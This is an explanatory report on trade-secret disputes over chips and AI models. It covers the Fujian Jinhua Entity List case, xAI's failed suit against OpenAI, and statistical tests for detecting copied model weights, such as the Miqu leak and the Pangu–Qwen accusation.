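A committee chaired by the Commerce Department decides who goes on the Entity List. The State, Defense and Energy departments also have seats, as does the Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but only a unanimous vote can remove one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018). One department can therefore keep a company on the list indefinitely.

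The committee needs only "reasonable cause", and it does not have to hold a hearing or invite comments. In Jinhua's case, it found a "significant risk" of future activities against US national security interests, but the published rule did not give the facts behind that finding.

The licence requirement applies to foreign suppliers as well as American ones, because US export rules cover American products wherever they are and many foreign products with enough American content. For Jinhua, it covered all goods, software and technology subject to those rules, and officials would presume that licence applications should be denied. Unlike blocking sanctions, a listing does not freeze the company's money or stop it from selling its products, so it hurts only a company that needs American supplies. A chip plant is vulnerable because it depends on specialised machines and the engineers who maintain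 them.

An acquittal does not automatically take a company off the list, but a listed company can ask the committee in writing to reconsider. Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network-monitoring equipment, got off the list in 2024, eight months after its designation, by pulling out of dozens of countries and reforming its business. If the committee refuses, the company has few options, because Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual court review of government agencies.

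### What the listing did to Jinhua

Jinhua had a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers (silicon discs that each hold many chips) a month. It was a few months from starting full-scale production, with a target of about 60,000 a month. Bloomberg reported that staff from the American supplier Applied Materials left on the day of the ban and that the Dutch firm ASML pulled out within days. One engineer said that only Xi Jinping and Donald Trump could save the company.

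UMC suspended its work for Jinhua almost at once. By early 2019 more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent there had gone home, according to BusinessDay, and Jinhua was running out of imported materials. The indictment was partly responsible. The government unsealed it two days after the listing took effect, and a US official said the engineers seemed to fear the legal risk of staying. But an indictment doesn't stop anyone from shipping machines or chemicals, so the listing probably did most of the damage to the plant.

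The listing held Jinhua back only temporarily, and it did not keep China out of the DRAM business. By late 2022 Huawei staff were reportedly helping Jinhua restart production, this time of logic chips (Lu, *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei*). In 2018 analysts at Samsung Securities reported a widespread belief that Jinhua and another Chinese DRAM maker, now called CXMT, would both have to leave the market. CXMT has instead become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with 9.5% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

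### Prevention or punishment without proof?

Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury and, five years and four months after the listing, acquitted it of two conspiracy charges and one charge of economic espionage. She concluded that prosecutors had not proved that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, according to Air Freight News' *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*. Her one-page order does not discuss her reasons, the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) noted, so it is hard to tell which part of the case failed. UMC's plea had established that UMC held a stolen secret, but a conviction required proof of what Jinhua itself had done and known.

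The argument for acting early is that a verdict in 2024 would have come too late. A plant that reached full production in 2019 would have sold chips for about five years before the trial ended. Micron's lawsuit and the government's civil suit could have kept the chips out of the United States, but Jinhua was built to supply China. An export licence is also a privilege, so the government doesn't need to prove a crime before refusing to let someone buy American machines. An acquittal means that prosecutors failed to remove reasonable doubt, not that Jinhua was innocent.

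On the other side, the listing was in practice a severe punishment. It halted a $6 billion plant with about 1,000 staff, whereas UMC, which admitted to theft, paid $60 million and stayed in business. A low standard of proof also leads to mistakes. If officials listed every company that they thought 60% likely to have stolen a secret, about four in ten would be innocent. Jinhua also lacked the protections that a defendant has when a US court grants a preliminary injunction before trial. The judge normally hears both sides first and can make the claimant put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong.

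Much of the official reason for listing Fujian Jinhua would apply equally to an honest competitor with a large subsidy. The US Department of Commerce said in *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua)* (2018) that the new production, "in light of the likely U.S.-origin technology", threatened the long-term viability of American companies that supply memory chips for military systems. Lawder (2018), in *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*, described a fear that cheap Chinese chips would drive those suppliers out of business. Cheap chips would do that whether or not anyone had stolen the design, though the theft made the listing easier to justify.

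The case for a temporary listing in October 2018 was strong because Taiwan had already charged UMC, a US grand jury had indicted Jinhua, and a few months' delay could have made the remedy useless. It is much harder to justify a listing with no end date, no published evidence and no duty to reconsider after an acquittal. If listings based on theft expired after two years unless the committee renewed them and gave reasons, the government could still act almost as quickly, and companies would get at least some chance to respond.

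### China's countermoves

UMC and Jinhua began their patent suits in Fuzhou the month after Micron sued them in California. The Fuzhou court granted an injunction against Micron within six months, faster than any court in the dispute had acted against UMC or Jinhua. Micron (2018) called the suits retaliation and complained that the court had ruled before hearing its defence. The US government had likewise not heard Jinhua's defence before adding it to the Entity List. The blog China IPR (2018) pointed to many similarities between the Fuzhou suits and another Fujian case, in which the Chinese equipment maker AMEC had sued its American rival Veeco.

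The companies' suits were probably retaliation, given the timing, though patent suits are also a common way to gain leverage in a commercial dispute. It is less clear whether the court was retaliating. It sits in the province whose government was backing Jinhua, which is reason for suspicion but not proof that anyone told the judges what to do. The damage was small, since the products made up slightly more than 1% of Micron's revenue. President Trump made it sound much larger in a 2019 speech at the United Nations, when he said Micron was banned from selling its own goods in China.

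The restrictions of May 2023 were more serious. After a seven-week review, China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products posed serious security risks and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no technical details. Micron warned that about half of its sales to China-based customers, or a low double-digit percentage of its worldwide revenue, might be at risk, according to Bloomberg (2023).

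The ban was probably retaliation, though more for US chip policy in general than for Jinhua's listing, which is the Daily Journal's explanation. The ban came four and a half years after that listing. A likelier trigger is the broad controls on chip exports to China that the United States introduced in October 2022, followed that December by the listing of YMTC, another Chinese memory maker. Micron was also a convenient target because Chinese buyers could get similar chips from South Korean or domestic suppliers. A real security concern is possible, but nobody outside the regulator can assess it without evidence.

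It may still have helped to end the dispute. Micron's chief executive visited China, the company promised to invest another 4.3 billion yuan (about $600 million) in its Chinese packaging plant, and in December it settled with Jinhua. Six years of legal bills and a weak case could also explain the settlement. But before suing a Chinese state company, a company with a large business in China has to consider what Beijing can do to it, however strong its claim is.

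### Taiwan, South Korea and the European Union

Taiwan has made its penalties much harsher since the UMC case. In 2022 it amended its National Security Act to punish theft of "national core key technologies", which include the most advanced chipmaking processes. The maximum sentence is 12 years in prison for a thief who acts for a foreign power, and 10 years for one who only intends the secret to be used abroad.

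The first big test involved a company from a friendly country. Chen Li-ming left TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, for the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chipmaking machines. He used former colleagues to obtain secrets about TSMC's most advanced process, the 2-nanometre, hoping to help Tokyo Electron win more orders from TSMC, according to Tuoi Tre News. Prosecutors indicted him in August 2025, and a court sentenced him to 10 years in April 2026. Three TSMC engineers got between two and six years, Taiwan News reported. The court also fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) for failing to supervise its staff, but suspended the fine for three years. Tokyo Electron's shares fell by more than 4% in the week the case became public, according to Fortune (2025), which cost its shareholders far more than the fine would have.

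The trial took eight months, compared with nearly three years for UMC's. Having the victim, the evidence and the defendants all in Taiwan helped speed it up.

South Korea also has a special law for core technologies, which sets a minimum sentence of three years for taking them abroad. Since July 2025 prosecutors have needed to show only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad, not that this was his purpose, which is easier than what prosecutors had to prove in Ding's case. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years for leaking DRAM technology to CXMT. That December, prosecutors charged ten more people over Samsung's 10-nanometre-class DRAM, and alleged that one researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. Copying by hand leaves no upload log like the one used to convict Ding. Long sentences may deter other engineers,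 but they do not stop CXMT from using the technology it already has.

By contrast, the European Union's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives owners civil remedies and leaves criminal penalties to member states. A court can halt production or sales, seize suspect goods before trial and later order their recall or destruction. The owner can sue an importer that knew, or should have known, that the goods benefited significantly from a stolen secret, even if the importer had no part in the theft.

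The directive also protects defendants in ways that the Entity List does not. An interim order lapses at the defendant's request if the owner fails to begin a full case within about a month, and an owner whose claim fails may have to compensate the defendant. If Jinhua had exported to Europe, Micron could have asked a court there to stop Jinhua's chips at the border, but no European court could have stopped Jinhua from making them in Fujian and selling them in China.

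## xAI v. OpenAI: proving that a rival used a secret

Micron could show that UMC had used its designs because Taiwanese investigators searched UMC's offices. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no such help when it sued OpenAI in September 2025. It alleged that several employees had taken secrets, including the code of its AI model Grok, as they left for jobs at OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit twice, the second time for good, because xAI could describe what its employees had done but not OpenAI's own conduct.

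### The suit against the engineer

Xuechen Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million for his xAI shares. He resigned three days later. xAI alleged that he renamed and compressed the files and deleted his browser history and system logs. It also alleged that he later admitted taking the files in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present.

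xAI sued Li on 28 August. The day before, FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room and seized phones and computers, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. On 2 September Lin granted a restraining order. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and accounts for up to 14 days. It also barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its information. xAI got this order within five days of suing.

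Li invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Lin ruled that Li had to sit for questioning but could refuse to answer particular questions. The dismissal of the case against OpenAI does not end the suit against Li, who denies wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*.

### The suit against OpenAI

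xAI told Lin that eight employees had left for OpenAI in quick succession. Besides Li, it accused an engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code to his own device, and a finance executive of taking plans for data centres. It also pointed out that Li and Fraiture had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had downloaded files while negotiating their job offers.

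OpenAI replied that Fraiture had deleted his copies before he started work there and that Li had never worked for the company. It had offered Li a job on 28 July, three days after the alleged copying, and soon withdrew the offer. The recruiter could have encouraged Li earlier, but these dates are not evidence of that.

In February 2026 Lin held that xAI might have a case against some of its former employees but not against OpenAI, their new employer. xAI had alleged no facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged the thefts, or received or used the files. An employer can also be liable for what its staff do as part of their jobs, but Li had never become an employee. Beck Reed Riden pointed out that xAI could not argue that Li had used its secrets at OpenAI, because the order had kept him out of the company.

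Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

xAI's final version relied on one event, a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. He allegedly described how xAI had trained Grok 4 and showed or read out a slide marked "confidential". On 15 June Lin dismissed this version without permission to amend it. Asking a candidate about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, she held, and OpenAI's engineers might have thought "confidential" referred to the recruitment talks. She also held that merely receiving a secret is not enough, because a company "acquires" a secret only by doing something to get it, according to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026).

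Her point about what the engineers knew seems right on these facts. The rule about passive receipt is easier to challenge, because the statute does not say that the recipient must ask for the secret. But if listening were enough, any candidate could expose a company to a lawsuit by disclosing a secret in an interview. The rule also doesn't protect a company that uses what it knows to be a stolen secret, because use is a separate wrong, though the owner must prove it.

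xAI, now part of SpaceX, appealed to the Ninth Circuit in July, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI asked for about $1 million in legal fees, which a court can award when a claim is made in bad faith. Lin refused in September because the claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious", as Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*, reported.

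Apple has since sued OpenAI with the kind of allegations that xAI lacked. Apple says a former engineer kept his Apple laptop and used a software bug to download files while working at OpenAI. It also says OpenAI's chief hardware officer told candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews for "show and tell". If he did, OpenAI sought Apple's secrets. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets, and in October it accused one of its own former employees of taking files to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*.

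### What an owner must prove

Both suits rely on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The table applies the Act's main elements to three things a rival might want: a model's weights, a training recipe (the methods and settings used to train the model) and a dataset mixture (the share of each kind of material in the training data, and when each kind is used during training).

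| What the owner must show | Weights | Training recipe | Dataset mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precisely identified secret | Easy: a particular file | Hard: the owner must separate its own methods from published ones | Fairly easy: named sources and exact percentages |
| Reasonable measures to protect it | Strict access limits, since few staff need the file | Confidentiality agreements and document controls, since many staff need parts of it | The same, though anyone can memorise a few numbers |
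| Improper means | Easy to infer if a rival has an unreleased file, since separate training runs don't produce identical weights | Harder to infer, since rivals often find similar methods themselves | Harder to infer, since rivals can run their own experiments |
| Acquisition, disclosure or use | Access logs, or a comparison of the two models' weights | Code history, training logs and messages | Data settings, training logs and messages |

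An owner has to describe its secret precisely enough that the defendant knows what it is accused of taking. California law requires owners to identify their secrets before they can demand evidence about them. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that the federal Act has no such rule, so an owner could read its rival's code first and then claim the best parts as its own secrets. Lin planned to set a date after which xAI could not add secrets to its list, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

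Vagueness hurt xAI in a different case, when it tried to block a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. A judge refused in March 2026, criticising xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The exact proportions of web pages and code in a model's training data might be worth millions, but disclosing only that the model learned from both gives away very little.

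xAI would probably have satisfied the requirement of reasonable measures. It said that it limited access to Grok's code to a small group, monitored unusual downloads and made departing staff certify that they had returned everything. Google's looser controls were enough for the jury that convicted Linwei Ding.

Since reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, a rival that finds the same mixture through its own experiments has done nothing wrong. (Whether it may learn from another model's outputs is a separate dispute.)

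On the last element, some states let an owner argue that a former employee will inevitably use the secrets he knows in a similar job. California rejects this argument because it would work like a ban on joining a competitor, which the state does not allow. xAI therefore had to show that OpenAI had acquired, disclosed or used a trade secret, even if the employees' new jobs were similar to their old ones.

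### Outward signs and internal records

Courts have let trade secret owners who had no access to a rival's files rely on outward signs of use. Autodesk's claims survived an early challenge because a competitor's software had the same bugs as Autodesk's, and two teams are unlikely to make the same mistakes independently. In another case, a company that had never been able to make a compact hose released one soon after seeing someone else's confidential design.

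The self-driving company WeRide won an injunction in 2019 against a start-up founded by its former chief executive. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after another WeRide employee left to join it, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The start-up had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide's, a position that WeRide's code required.

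These signs are less informative in AI. Laboratories release better models every few months and learn from the same papers, so a sudden improvement may have an innocent explanation. A finished model does not include its training code or recipe, and different recipes can produce similar abilities. A list of failed experiments could save a rival months without leaving any sign in its product. Stolen weights are an exception, because statistical tests can check whether one model derives from another.

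To show that a rival used a secret, an owner has to prove which recipe the rival's engineers followed, not why the model answers as it does. Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty to model builders' own incomplete understanding of how large models work. That matters more for damages than for proving use, because a court setting damages has to decide how much of the model's performance came from the secret.

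The best evidence is in the rival's own records, which the secret's owner can demand through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant material. A code history shows who made each change and when. Training logs record the settings of each run, including failed ones, and messages may show where an idea came from. Missing records of failed attempts can also suggest copying, because a team that finds a good recipe by itself usually tries many worse ones first.

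An owner normally gets this material only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so it may need evidence that the rival used its secret before it can get the records that could show this. Judges have good reason to require this, since a company could otherwise sue on a hunch and read its competitor's most valuable code. A judge could reduce that risk by letting an independent expert inspect a few records first. This would make the most sense where the owner has strong proof of a theft and the employee went on to do similar work for the rival.

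### An invented recipe

Suppose an AI company, Alder, spends $12 million on 300 small training runs to find the best mixture of data. The runs produce a table of exact shares for eight kinds of text, with the share of mathematics rising from 6.5% to 21% in the last tenth of training. An engineer, Nadia, photographs the table and joins a rival, Birch. Five months later, Birch releases a model that is much better at mathematics.

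Nadia may have kept the photograph to herself, so suppose the chance that Birch used the table starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If Birch used it, the improvement was certain. But a quarter of similar companies improved as much in the same period without it, so the improvement is only four times as likely if Birch used the table as if it didn't. The odds become 4 to 4, or 50%, and Alder needs more than 50% to win. A judge wouldn't do this calculation at the start of a case, but might well dismiss the complaint because honest research explains the improvement equally well.

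Suppose the case reaches discovery, and Birch's code history shows that someone entered the same eight shares and the same late increase in mathematics nine days after Nadia arrived. The logs show no earlier experiments. If an independent team had a one in 1,000 chance of choosing those numbers, the odds that Birch used the table rise to 1,000 to 1. The logs could instead clear Birch by showing 200 experiments that began before Nadia left Alder and gradually approached a similar mixture.

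### Damages, injunctions and deletion

The Act lets a court award the owner's actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the defendant not already counted in that loss. If Alder lost $3 million in profits and Birch saved $10 million in experiments, the award would be $13 million. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount, bringing the total to at most $39 million. Alternatively, the court can award a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what Birch would have paid for a licence.

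Courts disagree about when a trade secret's owner can recover the research costs that the defendant saved, which may be the largest part of an AI company's claim. In 2020 the Seventh Circuit upheld a $140 million award for saved costs under Wisconsin law. In 2023 the Second Circuit threw out a similar award of about $285 million under the federal Act, partly because the owner still had a valuable secret and an injunction had stopped the defendant from using it. Under the Second Circuit's approach, Alder might recover only its $3 million in lost profits, before any addition for wilfulness.

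An injunction can stop Birch from using the table, perhaps for as long as its own experiments would have taken. The Act does not let a court bar someone from taking a job. Any conditions on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not just on what the person knows. The order against Li fits this rule fairly well, because it restricted his work only until xAI's information was gone.

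In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have federal officers seize property without warning the defendant. The trade secret's owner must show that the defendant would evade an ordinary order and would hide or destroy the material if warned, and the court must hold a hearing within seven days. This could work for a laptop that someone is taking to the airport, but not for weights that someone has already copied to servers in several countries.

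A court could probably order a company to delete a model, since the Act allows orders requiring "affirmative actions" to protect a secret. The argument for deletion is strongest when the model consists of stolen weights. It is weaker for Birch's model, because the table was one input to a training run that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A judge would probably prefer to make Birch pay. In a partial precedent from consumer protection law, a 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete algorithms it had developed using customers' photos.

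### Reach abroad

The Act covers conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or company, or if an act "in furtherance of" the offence took place in the United States. Motorola Solutions, an American maker of two-way radios, used the second ground against its Chinese rival Hytera. Hytera had hired three engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought thousands of confidential files, including source code.

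A Chicago jury awarded Motorola $764.6 million against Hytera in 2020, and the trial judge later reduced the award to $543.7 million. Of that, $407.4 million came under the Defend Trade Secrets Act and included profits from sales around the world. The Seventh Circuit upheld that part in 2024 because Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, which the court treated as using the secrets in the United States. By the same reasoning, a foreign AI company that trained a model with a stolen recipe and marketed the model to Americans could owe damages for its sales worldwide. Collecting the money could be difficult if the company had no property in the United States.

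An owner can also ask the US International Trade Commission to ban imports that benefit from a stolen secret. The commission cannot award damages, but it can act even if the whole theft happened abroad. In 2011 an appeals court upheld the commission's ban on railway wheels from a Chinese company, which had obtained an American firm's secret process in China and used it to make the wheels.

The threat of an import ban can lead to a large settlement. In 2021 the commission barred the South Korean battery maker SK Innovation from importing certain batteries for ten years, with exceptions for some carmakers. It had ruled for SK's rival LG by default because SK had destroyed evidence, so LG did not have to prove use at a full hearing. Two months later, SK agreed to pay LG about $1.8 billion.

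These bans would be of limited use against a stolen AI model. In 2015 an appeals court held that the commission's power covers physical goods, not data sent electronically. The commission could perhaps block imports of robots containing stolen weights, but not a chatbot that Americans use over the internet.

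## Miqu and Pangu: testing whether weights were copied

Copied weights are easier to detect in a rival's model than the kind of training secrets that xAI accused OpenAI of taking. Anyone who has both models can compare their weights, and some tests require only the suspect model's answers.

### Weights that got out

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but this had little effect because people were already sharing the files.

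In late January 2024 a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a Paris AI company, and that it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test. Users guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised". (Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware.)

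Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak on 31 January, according to Dataconomy (2024). He said an employee of an early customer, which he did not name, had leaked a watermarked copy of an old model that Mistral had made by retraining Meta's Llama 2. He apparently commented on the upload, suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not ask for its removal.

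As of December 2026, no government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The US agencies' accusations of September 2026 concerned models' outputs, and Linwei Ding took documents about hardware and software. The lack of public confirmation is weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a competent spy agency would try to avoid detection and a company that discovered the theft might have reasons to keep quiet.

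### How well laboratories guard their weights

Discussions of weight theft usually start with RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which attackers could use each one, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each class.

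| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
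| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Outsiders can't say with much confidence which level any laboratory has reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that laboratories do not state their level publicly and that some weights still sat on researchers' own machines and laptops, though laboratories were increasingly keeping them inside data centres.

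SL5 is probably still some way off. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the RAND study that defined SL5, called for a national effort to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, May 2026) is the first version of a standard for what SL5 should require. If specialists were still drafting the requirements then, it is unlikely that any company had already met them.

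The simplest way to detect someone copying weights out of the network is to monitor how much data leaves it. Two terabytes would take about 27 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the laboratory limits traffic out of the secure area to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes more than 18 days, which gives staff much longer to notice. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits.

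A laboratory can also log every program and person that reads the weight files, and raise an alert when one of them has no reason to read them. It can require two people to approve access, so that a thief needs an accomplice or a second stolen account. These controls don't help much once a partner legitimately holds a copy. Mistral's customer already had the files, and the public noticed the leak because the model appeared on a website.

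### The accusation against Huawei

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had started from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model that Alibaba had published.

"MoE" stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which the model uses only some of its parts for each token. A developer can convert an ordinary model to this design by duplicating parts of it and training the result further, which is called upcycling. Upcycling could have turned a model with 14 billion parameters into one with 72 billion.

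*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), a paper from HonestAGI, compared the models' attention weights, which control how a model relates each word to the others. Every layer of these models has four tables of attention weights, called query, key, value and output. The group calculated the standard deviation of each table, which measures how widely its numbers are spread, and plotted the values from the first layer to the last, producing four curves for each model. The group then rescaled the curves so that only their shapes mattered and calculated the correlation between different models' curves, where 1 means identical shapes and 0 means no relationship.

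Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867 for query, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also checked some models known to be related, including a Qwen model that Alibaba had made by upcycling. Its curves still closely resembled those of its parent.

Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim the next day. It said the model was not "based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accuser, who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese site TMTPost. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism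 claims* reported that Huawei said it had labelled and properly licensed the open-source code it used. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but the code that runs a model is separate from its weights.

Claims from whistle-blowers added to the pressure on Huawei, according to *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

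The main technical objection was that unrelated models can also look alike. In *LLM Fingerprint*, a reply to critics, HonestAGI conceded that some models overlap in their value and output curves, which were the two highest of Pangu's four scores, but answered that Pangu matched Qwen almost everywhere, including in parts outside attention. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but the matches are not independent. Two companies that use similar designs and training settings might get similar curves in several places at once.

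The paper also gave no error rate, and twelve models are too few to show how often a score as high as 0.927 occurs by chance. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which the paper attributed to natural variation among models from one developer. If separately trained models can reach 0.9, 0.927 is much less striking than it looks beside 0.3 to 0.7.

The paper cited Huawei's statement that it had trained Pangu on 13 trillion tokens as proof that the fingerprint survives extensive training. That argument is circular because it assumes Huawei started from Qwen, which the paper was trying to show.

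The evidence justified an investigation but did not establish copying. Huawei could have answered much of it by releasing early checkpoints (copies of the model saved at the start of training), which would show whether the model began from random numbers.

### Shuffling a model's hidden units

Five months before the Pangu dispute, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presented a test, with a known error rate, for whether two models began from separate random starting weights. If they did, neither is a copy of the other, even if they share training data.

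The test relies on the order of a model's hidden units being arbitrary. A hidden unit is a small step in the calculation, with incoming weights that determine what it responds to and outgoing weights that determine what it passes on. Each layer has thousands of these units. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900 in the same layer, along with all their weights, doesn't change the model's answers.

Developers set the starting weights at random, so every order of the units is equally likely. Ordinary training then applies the same rule to every unit, regardless of its position. That training is therefore just as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the model itself.

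The test then compares the original with a suspect model. If the suspect was trained from its own random starting weights, its unit 5 has no connection to the original's unit 5, and the original should resemble it no more closely than the shuffled copies do. If the suspect was made by fine-tuning the original (training it further on a smaller set of examples), each unit is still in its old place, so the original matches the suspect much better than the shuffled copies do.

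The tester makes T shuffled copies of the original and counts how many resemble the suspect at least as closely as the original does, breaking ties at random. If that number is k, then

p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

With 99 shuffles there are 100 versions of the model, counting the original. If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to come anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. If it does come first, k is 0 and p is 1/100, or 0.01, the lowest value that 99 shuffles can give. If four shuffled copies did at least as well as the original, p would be 5/100, or 0.05.

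Zhu and colleagues ran this version on Llama 2-7B and other models of the same design. The third column follows from their p-values.

| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | Derived from it? | Shuffled copies at least as close, out of 99 | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original LLaMA-7B | No | 97 | 0.98 |
| Amber | No | 74 | 0.75 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 25 | 0.26 |
| Code Llama-7B | Yes | 0 | 0.01 |
| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | Yes | 0 | 0.01 |

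A p-value of 0.01 means that an independent model would score at least this well 1% of the time, not that there is a 1% chance the suspect is innocent. An auditor who screened 1,000 independent models would expect about ten to score that well, so a serious accusation needs a much smaller p-value.

More shuffles would provide one, but each takes computing time. Zhu and colleagues avoid them by pairing each unit in one model with its most similar partner in the other, using every unit once, and checking whether the partners occupy the same positions. If the models are independent, the pairing is a random order, and statisticians already know how often a random order would agree that well by chance. They then combine the p-values from all the layers with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Two layers with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined value of about 0.001, and because these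 models have 32 layers, the combined value can be much smaller.

This approach correctly identified all 69 related pairs among 210 model pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. It also gave no false alarm on two models that the researchers trained on the same data with the same method but from different random starts, which is the situation where the Pangu fingerprint is hardest to trust.

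They also applied the shortcut to Miqu. The result for Miqu and Llama 2-70B was again too small to store, whereas Llama 3.1-70B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.571. The test supports Mensch's account that Mistral built Miqu from Llama 2.

The exact guarantee holds only if nobody has rearranged the suspect model to disguise it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which matches up the two models' units using one set of weights, does so again using another set, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test also works on models of different designs, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for 141 pairs of independent models were spread about as evenly as true p-values would be.

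### Testing a model through its answers

A company accused of theft will rarely hand over its weights before a court orders it to. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) introduces a test that only requires querying the models. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both choose the same next token. The prompts avoid phrases such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete the same way.

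Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the tester repeats the comparison with control models that are definitely not the suspect's ancestors. Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 1,200. The gap between 50% and 40% is nearly eight times a typical chance fluctuation. The tester declares a match only if the suspect agrees with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

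On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the matches the test reported were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90% of the models that were derived from another (its recall). When the researchers tested a specific suspected parent instead of searching for one, precision was close to 100%.

Using more prompts improved recall but slightly lowered precision, because the test also detected faint similarities between models that were not parent and child. The choice of controls mattered more. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55% on one collection and below 10% on the more varied one. An accused company would have good reason to ask who chose the controls. If the accuser compared two medical models and used general chatbots as controls, ordinary similarities between medical models could look like copying.

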